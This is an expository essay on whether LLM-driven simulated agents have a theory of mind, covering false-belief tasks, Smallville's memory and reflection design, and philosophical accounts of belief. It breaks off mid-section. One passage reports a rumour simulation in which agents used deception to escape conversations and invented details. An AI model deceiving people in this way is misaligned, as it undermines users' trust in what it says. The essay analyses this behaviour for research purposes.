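# Theory of mind in simulated LLM agents: whether they can have one, and what it would add to social simulation

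## What a theory of mind is, and what is being asked of simulated agents

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. We use it when we see a neighbour patting his pockets at his front door and conclude that he wants his keys and thinks he has them on him. Psychologists have studied this capacity in apes and children since the late 1970s. Researchers now also study it in simulated agents, which are characters in a computer simulation whose thoughts, words and actions come from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They place these agents in simulated towns, markets and online networks and treat the results as evidence about people. How people deal with one another depends heavily on what they think others know and want, so it matters whether the same is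 true of the agents.

### The question about chimpanzees

The term "theory of mind" comes from the primate researchers Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states" to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour.

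Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had long experience with laboratory tests and commercial television. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were too high, outside the bars, or blocked by a box. The trainer froze the last five seconds of the tape, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks off a box. Later tapes showed problems unrelated to food, and she picked a key for a man in a locked cage and a burning wick for a man shivering beside a dead heater.

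Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah was attributing to the man a purpose and some knowledge of how to achieve it, but they seriously considered other explanations. She could not have solved the first set of tapes just by matching objects, because every object appeared in every scene. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, which requires no thought about anyone's mind. Or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done. To test this last explanation, they filmed the same problems with two actors, Sarah's favourite trainer and an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection, and let her choose between a good outcome and a bad one. She chose the good outcome in all eight trials with the trainer and in two of eight with the acquaintance. If she had been considering only what she would do herself, the actor's identity should have made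 no difference.

These tests do not establish that Sarah attributed *beliefs*. In each scene, the same solution suits both the man's view of his situation and the facts, which Sarah could see for herself. An animal that understood what the man wanted and how boxes and keys work would have scored just as well without any idea of what he believed. Premack and Woodruff tried to test whether she credited a small child with less knowledge than an adult. She mostly chose the correct solution for both. They called the result indeterminate, having recalled only afterwards that children of four and a half can do all six tasks.

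### False beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

A false-belief task supplies the missing case, in which the other individual believes something untrue. The subject must predict what that individual will do, and relying on the facts alone gives the wrong answer. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised such a task for children in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith staged the best-known version with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

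The right answer is the basket, because Sally left the marble there and still thinks it is there. Most children under four say the box. They know the marble is in the box and answer as though Sally knew it too. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. The high score of the children with Down syndrome suggested that the task measures something other than general intelligence, though psychologists have since become less sure what the task implies about autism. Current LLMs routinely pass written versions of the story, and researchers disagree about what this shows.

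Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. A story in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* contains both. Ayla moves a piece of chocolate from a drawer to a toy box while Murat is out of the room. Murat sees her through the window, but she does not notice him. He now has the true first-order belief that the chocolate is in the toy box, while Ayla has the false second-order belief that he thinks it is in the drawer. A child who hears the story should therefore say that Murat will look in the toy box and that Ayla expects him to look in the drawer.

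Children can usually answer the question about Murat at around four and the question about Ayla about two years later. Experimenters have to make sure that a wrong answer comes from the child's reasoning and not from forgetting the story. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* used a similar story about an ice-cream van, and put the second-order question only to children who had already answered one question about what happened in the story and another about what was really the case. The nesting can go further, as in "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", but Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

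*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews the main accounts of how people understand other minds. Some psychologists hold that children build up something like a scientific theory of other people, forming hypotheses and checking them against experience. Others hold that we use our own reasoning, asking what we would do if we had the other person's beliefs and desires. A third group proposes that the brain has a specialised module for the task. The definition of theory of mind is neutral between these accounts because it identifies the capacity by what it achieves. That neutrality is part of why we can ask about theory of mind in a machine at all.

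### Simulations and the agents in them

An agent-based model is a simulation in which patterns in a group arise from the behaviour of many individual agents. The economist Thomas Schelling built a famous one to study segregation. Agents of two kinds occupy squares on a grid. In each round, an agent checks what share of its neighbours are of its own kind and moves to an empty square if the share is below some threshold. Even when the threshold is low enough for agents to accept a fairly mixed neighbourhood, they tend to end up in separate blocks. The agents follow this rule without considering what their neighbours think.

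LLMs have brought a very different kind of agent into these models. An LLM is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. It produces a reply by predicting a small piece of text, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. To turn an LLM into a character, a researcher writes a persona, which describes the character's background and temperament. A program sends the LLM the persona, a description of the situation and a record of recent events, and the LLM generates what the character says or does. The program then updates the simulated world to reflect this and informs any other characters who would have noticed. For agents with a stored memory, which researchers call generative agents, the program also sends selected memories. A single LLM can supply every character in a town, because the characters differ only in the text that the program sends at each turn.

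Simulated agents may have little information about each other. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate over five issues in a job offer or a supply contract. Each agent receives the list of issues, a private table showing how many points the possible outcomes are worth to it, the score below which it should walk away, and the conversation so far. It returns a message, a complete proposed deal and a decision on whether to accept. It never sees the other side's table, so it can only infer what its partner wants from what the partner has said and offered.

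Researchers want such agents for social simulation, which *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes as using computational models to study how individual thinking, decisions and interaction give rise to collective phenomena. Studies with human participants are expensive, and representative samples are hard to obtain. *Position* (2025), a defence of LLM simulations as a research method, adds that they could let researchers explore historical counterfactuals or pilot a large policy change, but acknowledges that results to date have cast doubt on whether accurate and verifiable simulation is possible. LLM simulations are also harder to interpret than Schelling's model, in which a reader can trace how the rule produces the blocks on the grid. *Too Human to Model* (2025) points out that an LLM agent generates a narrative from the text it receives, and that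 the causal link from one agent's actions to the behaviour of the whole society becomes much harder to follow.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Asking whether a simulated agent has a theory of mind can mean asking whether it has beliefs of its own, whether it represents the beliefs of others, or whether observers merely find it convenient to describe it as if it represented them.

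A system can represent someone else's beliefs without having beliefs of its own, and the reverse is also possible. A program of a few lines could keep a list of the characters in a story and where each of them last saw the marble. When Anne moves the marble, the program changes Anne's entry but not Sally's, because Sally is out. When asked where Sally will look, it always returns "basket". The program represents what Sally believes, at least in the thin sense that it stores her information separately from the facts and uses it to make a prediction. Hardly anyone would say that the program itself believes anything. A three-year-old who answers "the box" does have beliefs about the marble, but she has failed to represent Sally's.

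People use the language of minds for systems that do much less than this. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s to imitate a therapist, did little more than repeat the patient's words and add a few prompts. Many people were nonetheless convinced that it understood them, according to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* LLM agents are far more fluent than ELIZA, so it is more tempting to describe them as having minds, but fluency is poor evidence either way. Li and colleagues make this point about what they call a partner model, an agent's representation of what one particular other agent wants, knows and will accept. An agent that has such a model and an agent that only produces plausible next lines can generate the same transcript, so a researcher who reads only the transcript cannot tell which one produced it.

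Some philosophers hold that having beliefs just is being the kind of thing whose behaviour others can reliably predict by attributing beliefs to it. On this view, if treating an agent as if it had beliefs predicts its behaviour well enough, there is no further question about whether it really has them. Others think that belief depends on the believer's internal state, however useful the attribution is to observers. Philosophers disagreed about this in the case of people and animals long before LLMs existed.

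Belief is also different from conscious feeling. A belief is a state that can be true or false and that, together with what its holder wants, shapes what the holder does. People still believe that the shop shuts at six while they are asleep or thinking about something else, and they need not feel anything in particular to believe it. Similarly, an agent might register that another character is sad, and predict that she will leave the party early, without feeling sad itself. Whether a simulated agent has a theory of mind is a question about beliefs, desires and intentions, and answering it would not settle whether the agent could feel anything.

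### A working term, and two disputes

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in artificial theory of mind*, wrote about "synthetic models of theory of mind" in robots, taking theory of mind to be the ability to form a predictive model of oneself and others. *Synthetic theory of mind* is a useful name for the corresponding capacity in simulated agents. It is judged by what the agent does, which leaves open whether the agent understands anything. By this standard, the marble program has a very small synthetic theory of mind that works for only one kind of story.

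It is not obvious how much more an agent should have to do. When Premack returned to the chimpanzee question, he asked whether the ape attributes states of mind to another and then *uses* them to predict and explain what the other does (quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes*, 2001). Cuzzolin also requires both prediction and explanation. Software in a self-driving car may forecast a pedestrian's path quite accurately without explaining why she is crossing the road, and on Cuzzolin's view that is not enough. He also asks that the model keep changing with experience, and complains that most earlier work on machines lacked a formal definition.

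Researchers disagree about whether an agent that talks as though it had beliefs, and as though it knew what others believe, really does so or only portrays a character who does. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) addressed part of this question by asking whether GPT-4, running in the Concordia simulation framework, draws genuine inferences from a social situation or relies on memorised language. Researchers also disagree about what theory of mind would add to a simulation. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) counts it among the things that LLM agents add to traditional models, and *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that a faithful simulation needs an explicit structure for how beliefs form and change. *Too Human to Model* warns that realistic agents can make a simulation less valid and harder to interpret.

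Deciding whether simulated agents have a theory of mind would not settle whether they are useful for social simulation. Schelling's agents have no beliefs about anyone, yet social scientists learned something about segregation from them. Similarly, bookkeeping no more complex than the marble program might make a simulated market behave more like a real one, even if nobody would say it had a mind.

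## How simulated agents act on past experience

An LLM retains nothing from one request to the next, so a simulated agent can act on its past only if the program includes that past in the text it sends. In a short negotiation, the program can send the whole conversation every time. A character that spends days in a town accumulates far too much to send, so the program has to select what to include. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) developed a selection method that most later simulations broadly follow.

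"Generative Agents" (Park et al., 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated small town in the style of the video game *The Sims*, with 25 inhabitants, all running on GPT-3.5, the LLM behind ChatGPT at the time. Each inhabitant began with one paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, keeps the pharmacy, lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program split this paragraph into phrases and stored each one in a list as one of John's first memories. It then added whatever he did or saw to the same list.

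### The memory stream and retrieval

Park and colleagues call this list the memory stream. Each entry is a short sentence stored with the time the program created it and the time the program last retrieved it. Most entries are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". An agent observes only what happens within its visual range, so two agents in the same town end up with different streams. Each agent also has its own map of the town, which records places as they were when the agent last saw them, so it can go out of date.

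The full memory stream would have been too long for GPT-3.5 to read at once, and irrelevant entries can distract a model even when everything fits. Summarising the stream worked badly. When Park and colleagues asked Isabella Rodriguez, an agent who works at Hobbs Cafe, what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences produced a vague answer about collaboration and cleanliness. When the program sent only the relevant memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

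To find the relevant memories, the program gives every entry in the stream a score:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of hours in the game since the program last retrieved the memory. The LLM rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program converts the text of the memory and a description of the situation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them.

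The three quantities have different ranges, so the program rescales each to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest value in the stream and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Park and colleagues set all three weights (the alphas) to 1, so the final score is the sum of the rescaled values.

Suppose that Isabella is wondering who could help her decorate the cafe, and that her stream holds only three memories. With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this, with each raw value followed by its rescaled value:

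| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty (1 hour ago) | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maria likes planning parties (20 hours ago) | 0.905 → 0.49 | 6 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 2.06 |
| A close friend is moving away (40 hours ago) | 0.818 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.25 | 1.25 |

The memory about Maria comes first although it is neither the newest nor the most important. The program adds memories to the prompt in ranked order until the prompt is full. If there were room for only one memory, the LLM would receive only the one about Maria.

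Retrieving a memory resets its recency, so the agent becomes more likely to retrieve it again. Because of the rescaling, a memory's score also depends on the other memories in the stream. Here, a modest difference in recency, between 0.995 and 0.818, counts for as much as the difference in importance between an empty refrigerator and the loss of a friend.

### Reflection, planning and reacting

Agents that relied only on remembered observations made some poor choices. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a simulated student writing a paper on gentrification, which of his acquaintances he would most like to spend an hour with. He chose Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories, even though the two had only ever passed each other.

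Reflection draws general conclusions from the stream. It begins when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The program sends the LLM the agent's 100 latest memories and asks which three high-level questions they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It uses each question to retrieve memories, including older ones, and asks the LLM for five insights, with the numbers of the memories that support each. One insight was that Klaus was dedicated to his research. The program stores these insights in the stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who was also absorbed in research.

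Planning addresses a different weakness. When an LLM is given Klaus's background and the time of day and asked what he does next, it sends him to lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00, though each answer is reasonable by itself. The program therefore prompts the LLM to outline the whole day in five to eight parts, then splits the outline into hours and the hours into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. It adds the plan to the stream too.

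Agents can change their plans in response to what they observe. At each step the program prompts the LLM with the agent's new observations to determine whether the agent should react. In one example, John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The program searches John's memory stream for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing. It finds that Eddy is John's son, is composing a piece for a class, and likes to walk in the garden when thinking about music. The LLM proposes that John ask Eddy about the composition, and the program rewrites the rest of John's plan to allow for the conversation.

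John's opening line comes from a prompt that contains his memories of Eddy. Eddy's reply comes from a second prompt, which contains Eddy's memories of John and the dialogue so far. Neither prompt is supposed to contain the other agent's private memories, so John's information about Eddy should come only from his own memory stream.

### The ablation

Park and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system at a time, to see what each one contributed. After two game days, they asked each agent 25 questions about itself, its memories, its plans, its reactions to surprises and its deeper impressions of others. For each agent, they collected answers from the full system, from three versions with access to less of the memory stream, and from a crowdworker who had watched a replay of the agent's life and inspected its memories.

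A hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers, one from each condition, by how believable they were. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which, like chess ratings, rise when a condition beats the others.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
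| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory at all. Park and colleagues included the crowdworkers as a check on basic competence, not as a measure of the best people can do, so beating them is only a modest achievement.

All the versions answered interview questions after the same two simulated days, which the agents had lived through with the full system. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate runs would have diverged, making the answers hard to compare. Du (2026) writes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that without reflection the agents' behaviour degenerated into repetition within 48 simulated hours, but nobody ran the town without reflection in this experiment. The ablation shows that access to reflections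 improved the interview answers, but not how the town would have turned out without them.

The evaluation also measured believability. Evaluators judged whether an answer was convincing for a character whose life they had watched. An agent could be believable without behaving as a real person would in its place or being right about its neighbours.

### The party

The best-known result is a Valentine's Day party that the town's agents organized together. Park and colleagues gave Isabella the intention of holding the party at the cafe, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the party. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them and spent the afternoon before the party decorating. Maria agreed to help, and that evening she asked Klaus to come with her.

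After two days, twelve agents besides Isabella had heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, among them a painter who was preparing a show. The other four said they were interested but had never planned to go. The number of agents who knew about Sam's candidacy for mayor rose from one, Sam himself, to eight of the 25. Park and colleagues confirmed that none of the agents had made up the news by finding the conversation in which each had learned it.

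The agents' memories were patchier than those figures suggest. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election, although he had heard that Sam was running. Isabella knew that Sam was running but added, without any basis, that he would make an announcement the next day. Tom was unsure whether there was a Valentine's Day party but remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved his memory of that plan but not his memory of hearing about the party, and a person would be unlikely to forget a party in this way.

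The agents were also unusually agreeable. Other agents suggested that Isabella turn her party into a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and she rarely refused, even when the idea was unrelated to her interests. Later she described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that this agreeableness came from instruction tuning, which trains an LLM to follow requests helpfully. If they are right, the agents' easy cooperation reflects how developers train chatbots more than how people in a village behave.

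### Agent memory since 2023

Pan (2026), in *Agentsensus*, describes the basic design, a private stream of memories for each character, scored by recency, importance and relevance, as still the dominant approach. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted retrieval for agents who host and attend social events. Researchers have mostly changed what goes into the memory and what happens to it later.

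*ScioMind* (2026), a simulation of how opinions shift, separates kinds of memory that Smallville kept in a single list. Each agent has a short window of recent messages, a long-term store of topics and stances, and a set of routines. After every step, it also writes a reflection that records how far its beliefs moved and how confident it is. A researcher can use these reflections to trace changes in the agent's own opinions, but they do not record what it thinks others believe.

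Agents now also start with a more detailed past. John Lin started with one paragraph of background. *MemoryForge* (2026) generates an autobiography at several levels of detail, with summaries of routine periods and full episodes mostly from the last five years.

Simulations differ in whether their agents forget. In Smallville, a memory falls in the ranking as it ages but is never deleted. *MASS* (2026) gives each memory a strength that declines along the forgetting curve that Hermann Ebbinghaus measured in himself in the nineteenth century. A new event strengthens older memories that resemble it. The program then deletes memories at random, with a probability that depends on their strength. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) names forgetting as a possible next direction for research on games and simulations.

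Some forgetting is unintended. Programs often save space by having the LLM summarise older memories, and later summarise the summaries. Each pass drops rare details, until the agent is left with a generic version of its own history, which Du calls summarisation drift. In a social simulation, a lost detail might be the remark that ended a friendship. *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents* (2026) addresses a related problem in AI research assistants, which receive information that conflicts or arrives out of order. It uses a second LLM to process each exchange in the background and reconcile contradictions. Park's scoring has no such step, so an outdated memory can outrank the one that corrects it.

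An agent could in principle manage its own memory by linking related entries or deleting stale ones. Pan gave agents commands for doing so, with instructions and worked examples. The agents constantly stored and recalled memories but never used the commands for linking, revising or forgetting them, with either of the two LLMs Pan tried. Du describes newer systems that use reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to good results, to learn when to store and discard memories. Even so, long simulations remain unreliable. *Sentipolis* (2026), which adds emotions to simulated agents, cites work showing that agents in long dialogues often attribute events to the wrong person, a serious error for an agent that has to keep track of who knows what.

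### One conversation, two memories

Private memories cause problems when two agents take part in the same event. Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute encountered this in Willowbrook, a village inspired by Smallville, with twelve characters and ten locations. Smallville's server kept a shared record of everyone's location and the state of each object. Mercer explains that Willowbrook had no such record, so beyond the initial descriptions, the village existed only in its inhabitants' memories.

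After each conversation, the program asked the LLM to summarise it once for each participant. In *Welcome to Willowbrook*, Mercer gives the example of Pedro and Maya talking about breakfast. Pedro's summary recorded that they had "decided on pancakes and berries for breakfast", while Maya's recorded that they had eaten them. The summaries sound similar, but breakfast has happened only in Maya's. Each summary then went into the prompts that produced the next actions, and the discrepancy grew. Mercer calls this prompt drift. In the worst case, the simulation had one character working in the library and eating lunch in the cafe at the same time.

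Mercer found that GPT-4 was better at changing the tense or perspective of a sentence than at summarising a conversation on someone's behalf. She therefore changed the program to request a single neutral summary and have the LLM rephrase it for each participant. She reports that this was highly effective at reducing the variation, but gives no figures.

Pan's system goes further and stores a shared event only once. When an agent records something, the program looks for existing records with a similar meaning, and an LLM judges whether any is equivalent. If one is, the program keeps the shorter text and lists both agents as its owners. An agent can retrieve only the records it owns. Pan tried this on four story worlds, among them *Hamlet* and a timeline of the war in Ukraine, and it added 22 to 44 per cent fewer entries than the closest rival design. An LLM judge rated the resulting stories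 about the same as stories produced with private memories. Duplicate records evidently did little visible harm over the 40 to 80 rounds of these simulations, but the characters, unlike Willowbrook's, had a common world to act in.

Both methods keep agents consistent about what happened, but they are less suited to representing a misunderstanding. Suppose Maya offered to cook as a joke and Pedro took her seriously. Two people could remember the same words from that conversation but have different beliefs about what Maya meant. For either agent to act on the difference, a neutral summary would have to include both readings, or the program would have to store them separately. Willowbrook's summaries conflicted because the LLM had written two incompatible accounts. No agent noticed the conflict or had misunderstood anything, although the result looked a little like a misunderstanding.

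### The rumour experiment

Rumours are a harder test than party invitations, because they may be false and people have reasons to hide their part in spreading them. N'yoma Diamond and Soumya Banerjee of the University of Cambridge simulated rumours in *I apologize for my actions* (2025). A short version discusses the implications for theory of mind. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) included it in *ToM4AI 2025*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind and AI.

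Diamond and Banerjee wanted to model how true and false information spreads by word of mouth in a small community. They argue that traditional agent-based models handle this poorly because the modeller must specify in advance everything an agent may do. So they ran controlled simulations with generative agents like Park's, which can decide for themselves whether to pass on what they hear. The modeller only has to plant an initial suggestion.

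The agents mostly did not pass the rumour on. Their conversations were realistic, but they resisted spreading misinformation unless the experimenters encouraged it. This resistance would be welcome in a chatbot but is a defect in a simulation, and *I apologize for my actions* acknowledges that it limits how realistically the agents can reproduce the way people spread information. In Smallville, by contrast, the news was true and harmless, and Isabella had a reason to tell everyone. The rumour may well have spread less because developers train LLMs to be polite and to avoid falsehoods, although the agents' resistance alone does not show that this was the cause.

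Diamond and Banerjee also report three kinds of social behaviour that they had not programmed. Agents used deception to get out of certain conversations. In encounters that Diamond and Banerjee call confrontation, an agent that had spread a rumour tried to verify it or apologised. Some agents went on to express remorse, which they call "internalized regret" and take as direct evidence that agents can internalise an experience and act on it.

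That last interpretation needs some care, because Park's architecture can produce the same behaviour by ordinary means. The program stores a sentence about spreading the rumour, a later reflection turns it into a statement of regret, and retrieval puts that statement into the prompt for the next conversation. The agent's past has then affected its behaviour, which is one reasonable meaning of "internalise", but it doesn't follow that the agent felt anything. Diamond and Banerjee had themselves argued in *On the Ethical Considerations of Generative Agents* (2024) that such agents are incapable of true emotion or intention, and that results obtained with them describe only the framework and its LLM, not how people behave.

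The short paper does not count how often each behaviour occurred, so it is better evidence that these behaviours are possible than that they are typical. To show that stored regret caused the later apologies, one would have to delete it from an agent's memory and rerun the next conversation.

Two faults in the simulations are directly relevant to theory of mind. One is what Diamond and Banerjee call contextual eavesdropping, in which the framework unintentionally leaks private information to an agent during an interaction. The other is behavioural poisoning, in which an agent is so sensitive to certain statements that they significantly alter its behaviour. The agents also made things up. Some inventions were plainly unrealistic, but others sensibly explained something the designers had overlooked and made the simulation more believable.

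They conclude that the behaviours suggest a "preliminary avenue" for considering elements of a theory of mind in LLM-based systems, but do not amount to genuine understanding or intentionality. They describe the expression of regret as possibly a rudimentary step towards representing aspects of human mental states, and *I apologize for my actions* adds that this holds only "in a constrained sense".

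### What a record of events can explain

Even that may overstate what regret shows about theory of mind, since an agent can express regret for its own actions with no idea of what anyone else believes. The same question applies to the other behaviours in Smallville and in the rumour experiment. Could an agent have produced them from only a record of events and a general knowledge of how people talk?

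The party did not require any of the town's inhabitants to represent what another inhabitant knew. Isabella had a stored intention and invited the people she met. Her guests had a stored invitation with a time and a place. Tamara Taylor told the interviewers that she did not know about the party, which was true because nobody had told her. The inhabitants had different information because the program kept a separate stream for each of them, much as the marble program kept separate entries for Sally and Anne. Whether the entries in Tamara's stream count as her beliefs is a further question. Isabella would have needed to represent what Klaus knew if, say, she had decided not to invite him because Maria had probably told him already.

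Reflection can take an agent a little further. In an interview, Maria was asked what she might get Wolfgang for his birthday. Without access to her reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked, despite their many conversations. With access, she suggested books or software for composing music mathematically, which was his interest. This is a very small partner model, in that Maria attributes an interest to a particular person and uses it to predict what would please him. Comparing the two answers also gives some reason to think that the stored insight made the difference.

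Maria's choice of a present for Wolfgang has the same limit as Sarah's choices with the videotapes. Maria can choose well by knowing what Wolfgang likes, without ever considering whether he believes something false. John's question to Eddy in the garden is similar. It draws on a stored fact about Eddy's habits, and a father who had only noticed that Eddy tends to take walks when he is composing would ask the same thing.

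An agent that remembers spreading a rumour, and knows what people usually say afterwards, can apologise to the victim without considering the victim's state of mind. One way to test for this is to use a victim who has not heard the rumour. An agent that realises this will hesitate, or at least explain what the apology is for, while an agent that works only from its record is likely to apologise without explanation. Likewise, an agent that tries to verify a rumour should ask someone who was in a position to know the truth, not just whoever is nearby.

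Deception is the most promising candidate for evidence of theory of mind, since deceiving someone means trying to make her believe something false. However, the deception that Diamond and Banerjee describe served to avoid conversations, and a stock excuse is enough for that. An agent that gets away from a neighbour by saying it has to mind its shop needs only a wish to leave and a familiar phrase. One could test for more by running the scene twice after the shop has closed, once with a neighbour who saw the agent lock up and once with a neighbour who did not. In both runs, the agent's memory would include the locked door and who was there when the agent locked it. If the agent offers the excuse only to the neighbour who did not see, it is taking account of what she knows.

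The experimenter would also have to read the prompts. If contextual eavesdropping had put the neighbour's memory of the locked door in the agent's prompt, the agent could choose the right excuse without inferring anything about her.

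## The case that simulated agents have beliefs

Isabella Rodriguez's memory stream contained several entries about the Valentine's Day party, and Tamara Taylor's contained none. Whether Isabella therefore *believed* there would be a party depends on what a belief is. Philosophers give three main kinds of answer, and some argue that agents like Isabella have beliefs under all three.

### Three accounts of belief

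Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, a woman who believes the shop shuts at six tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if it does. She goes at half past five if she wants milk, or walks past at seven if she wants to avoid the shopkeeper. Because the same belief produces different actions when combined with different desires, dispositionalists usually define belief and desire together.

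Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has the beliefs and desires an observer would attribute to it to make sense of its behaviour as rational. This could imply that thermometers have beliefs, so Dennett adds that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device would.

Representationalists, probably the largest group, think a belief is an internal state that causes behaviour and has content that can be true or false. Jerry Fodor added that such states must largely fit everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

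### Agents with memories and plans

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies these accounts to "language agents", which place an LLM inside a program that stores memories and plans. Its main example is Smallville. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini aim to show that such agents may have lives that go well or badly, but their argument about belief does not depend on that conclusion.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory stream, and for a desire, a sentence stating a goal. Isabella's goal, for example, was to hold the party. A dispositionalist can say that she was disposed to act in ways that would bring the party about if her memories were accurate. An interpretationist can point out that, without the goal, little would connect her many conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exaggerate when they write that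 she met every resident of the town, but their argument does not depend on this claim.

A representationalist usually has to infer a person's mental representations, but anyone can read the sentences in Isabella's file. Those sentences are true or false, they affect what she does, and an observer can use them to predict her next action. Fodor proposed that people think in an internal language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents the language of thought is English.

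Some philosophers could still deny that these agents have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences in his account of belief, so an agent that felt nothing would be a borderline believer at best. Psychofunctionalists define belief by its role in a scientific theory of human cognition, and an LLM with a text file may be too unlike a human brain to qualify. In reply to the first objection, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief do not require consciousness, and that we could recognise beliefs in visiting aliens before we knew whether they were conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) discusses the same agents and concludes, more tentatively, that the technology exists to create key properties of systems with wellbeing, but not necessarily the systems themselves.

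The weakest step is equating beliefs with stored sentences. Tom was unsure whether there was a party because the program had not retrieved his memory of hearing about it. One could say that he believed there was a party but failed to recall it, as people sometimes do. For a dispositionalist, that would depend on how often the program retrieves the memory, since an entry it never retrieves has no effect on what Tom does. Outdated entries are also a problem. "The refrigerator is empty" remains in the stream after someone has filled the refrigerator, perhaps next to an entry recording that it is full, and an agent that believed every stored sentence would believe both. It seems better to treat the stream as evidence from which the agent forms beliefs when the LLM reads part of it, which would make those beliefs depend heavily on the LLM.

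### What the LLM contributes

Much of what Isabella acts on was never in her memory stream. For example, the LLM had learned from its training text that people decorate for parties, so nobody had to store that fact for her.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether an LLM has internal representations and stable dispositions to act. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent something. It might have to carry information about the thing, be caused by it, share its structure, or have the function of tracking it. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on research into the networks' internal activity to argue that LLMs meet key conditions of all these theories. In a well-known example of such research, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and researchers found they could read the positions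 of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

The evidence for stable dispositions is weaker, because an LLM's answers can change with the wording of a prompt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that an LLM on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent. The case is stronger for a simulated agent, because its program sends the LLM the same description and goals with each request.

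Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take the interpretationist approach. They propose that a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever its prompt tells it to pursue, according to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026). A desire to be helpful would explain why Isabella so rarely refused suggestions for her party, but the LLM would have acquired that desire in training, not from anything written in her description.

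Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever begin with the ordinary things we say about LLMs, for example that one of them answered a question. We say this as literally and as reliably as we say it of people. Answering a question involves beliefs and intentions, they argue, so anyone who accepts the description has reason to accept that the LLM has beliefs and intentions. Simulation researchers use such descriptions all the time, as when they report that one agent, Isabella, invited another. But a sceptic can start from the premise that Isabella has no beliefs and conclude that, strictly speaking, she never invited anyone.

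### Degrees of confidence

People hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. Researchers often report how confident an LLM is in its answers, and *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) makes three claims about this practice.

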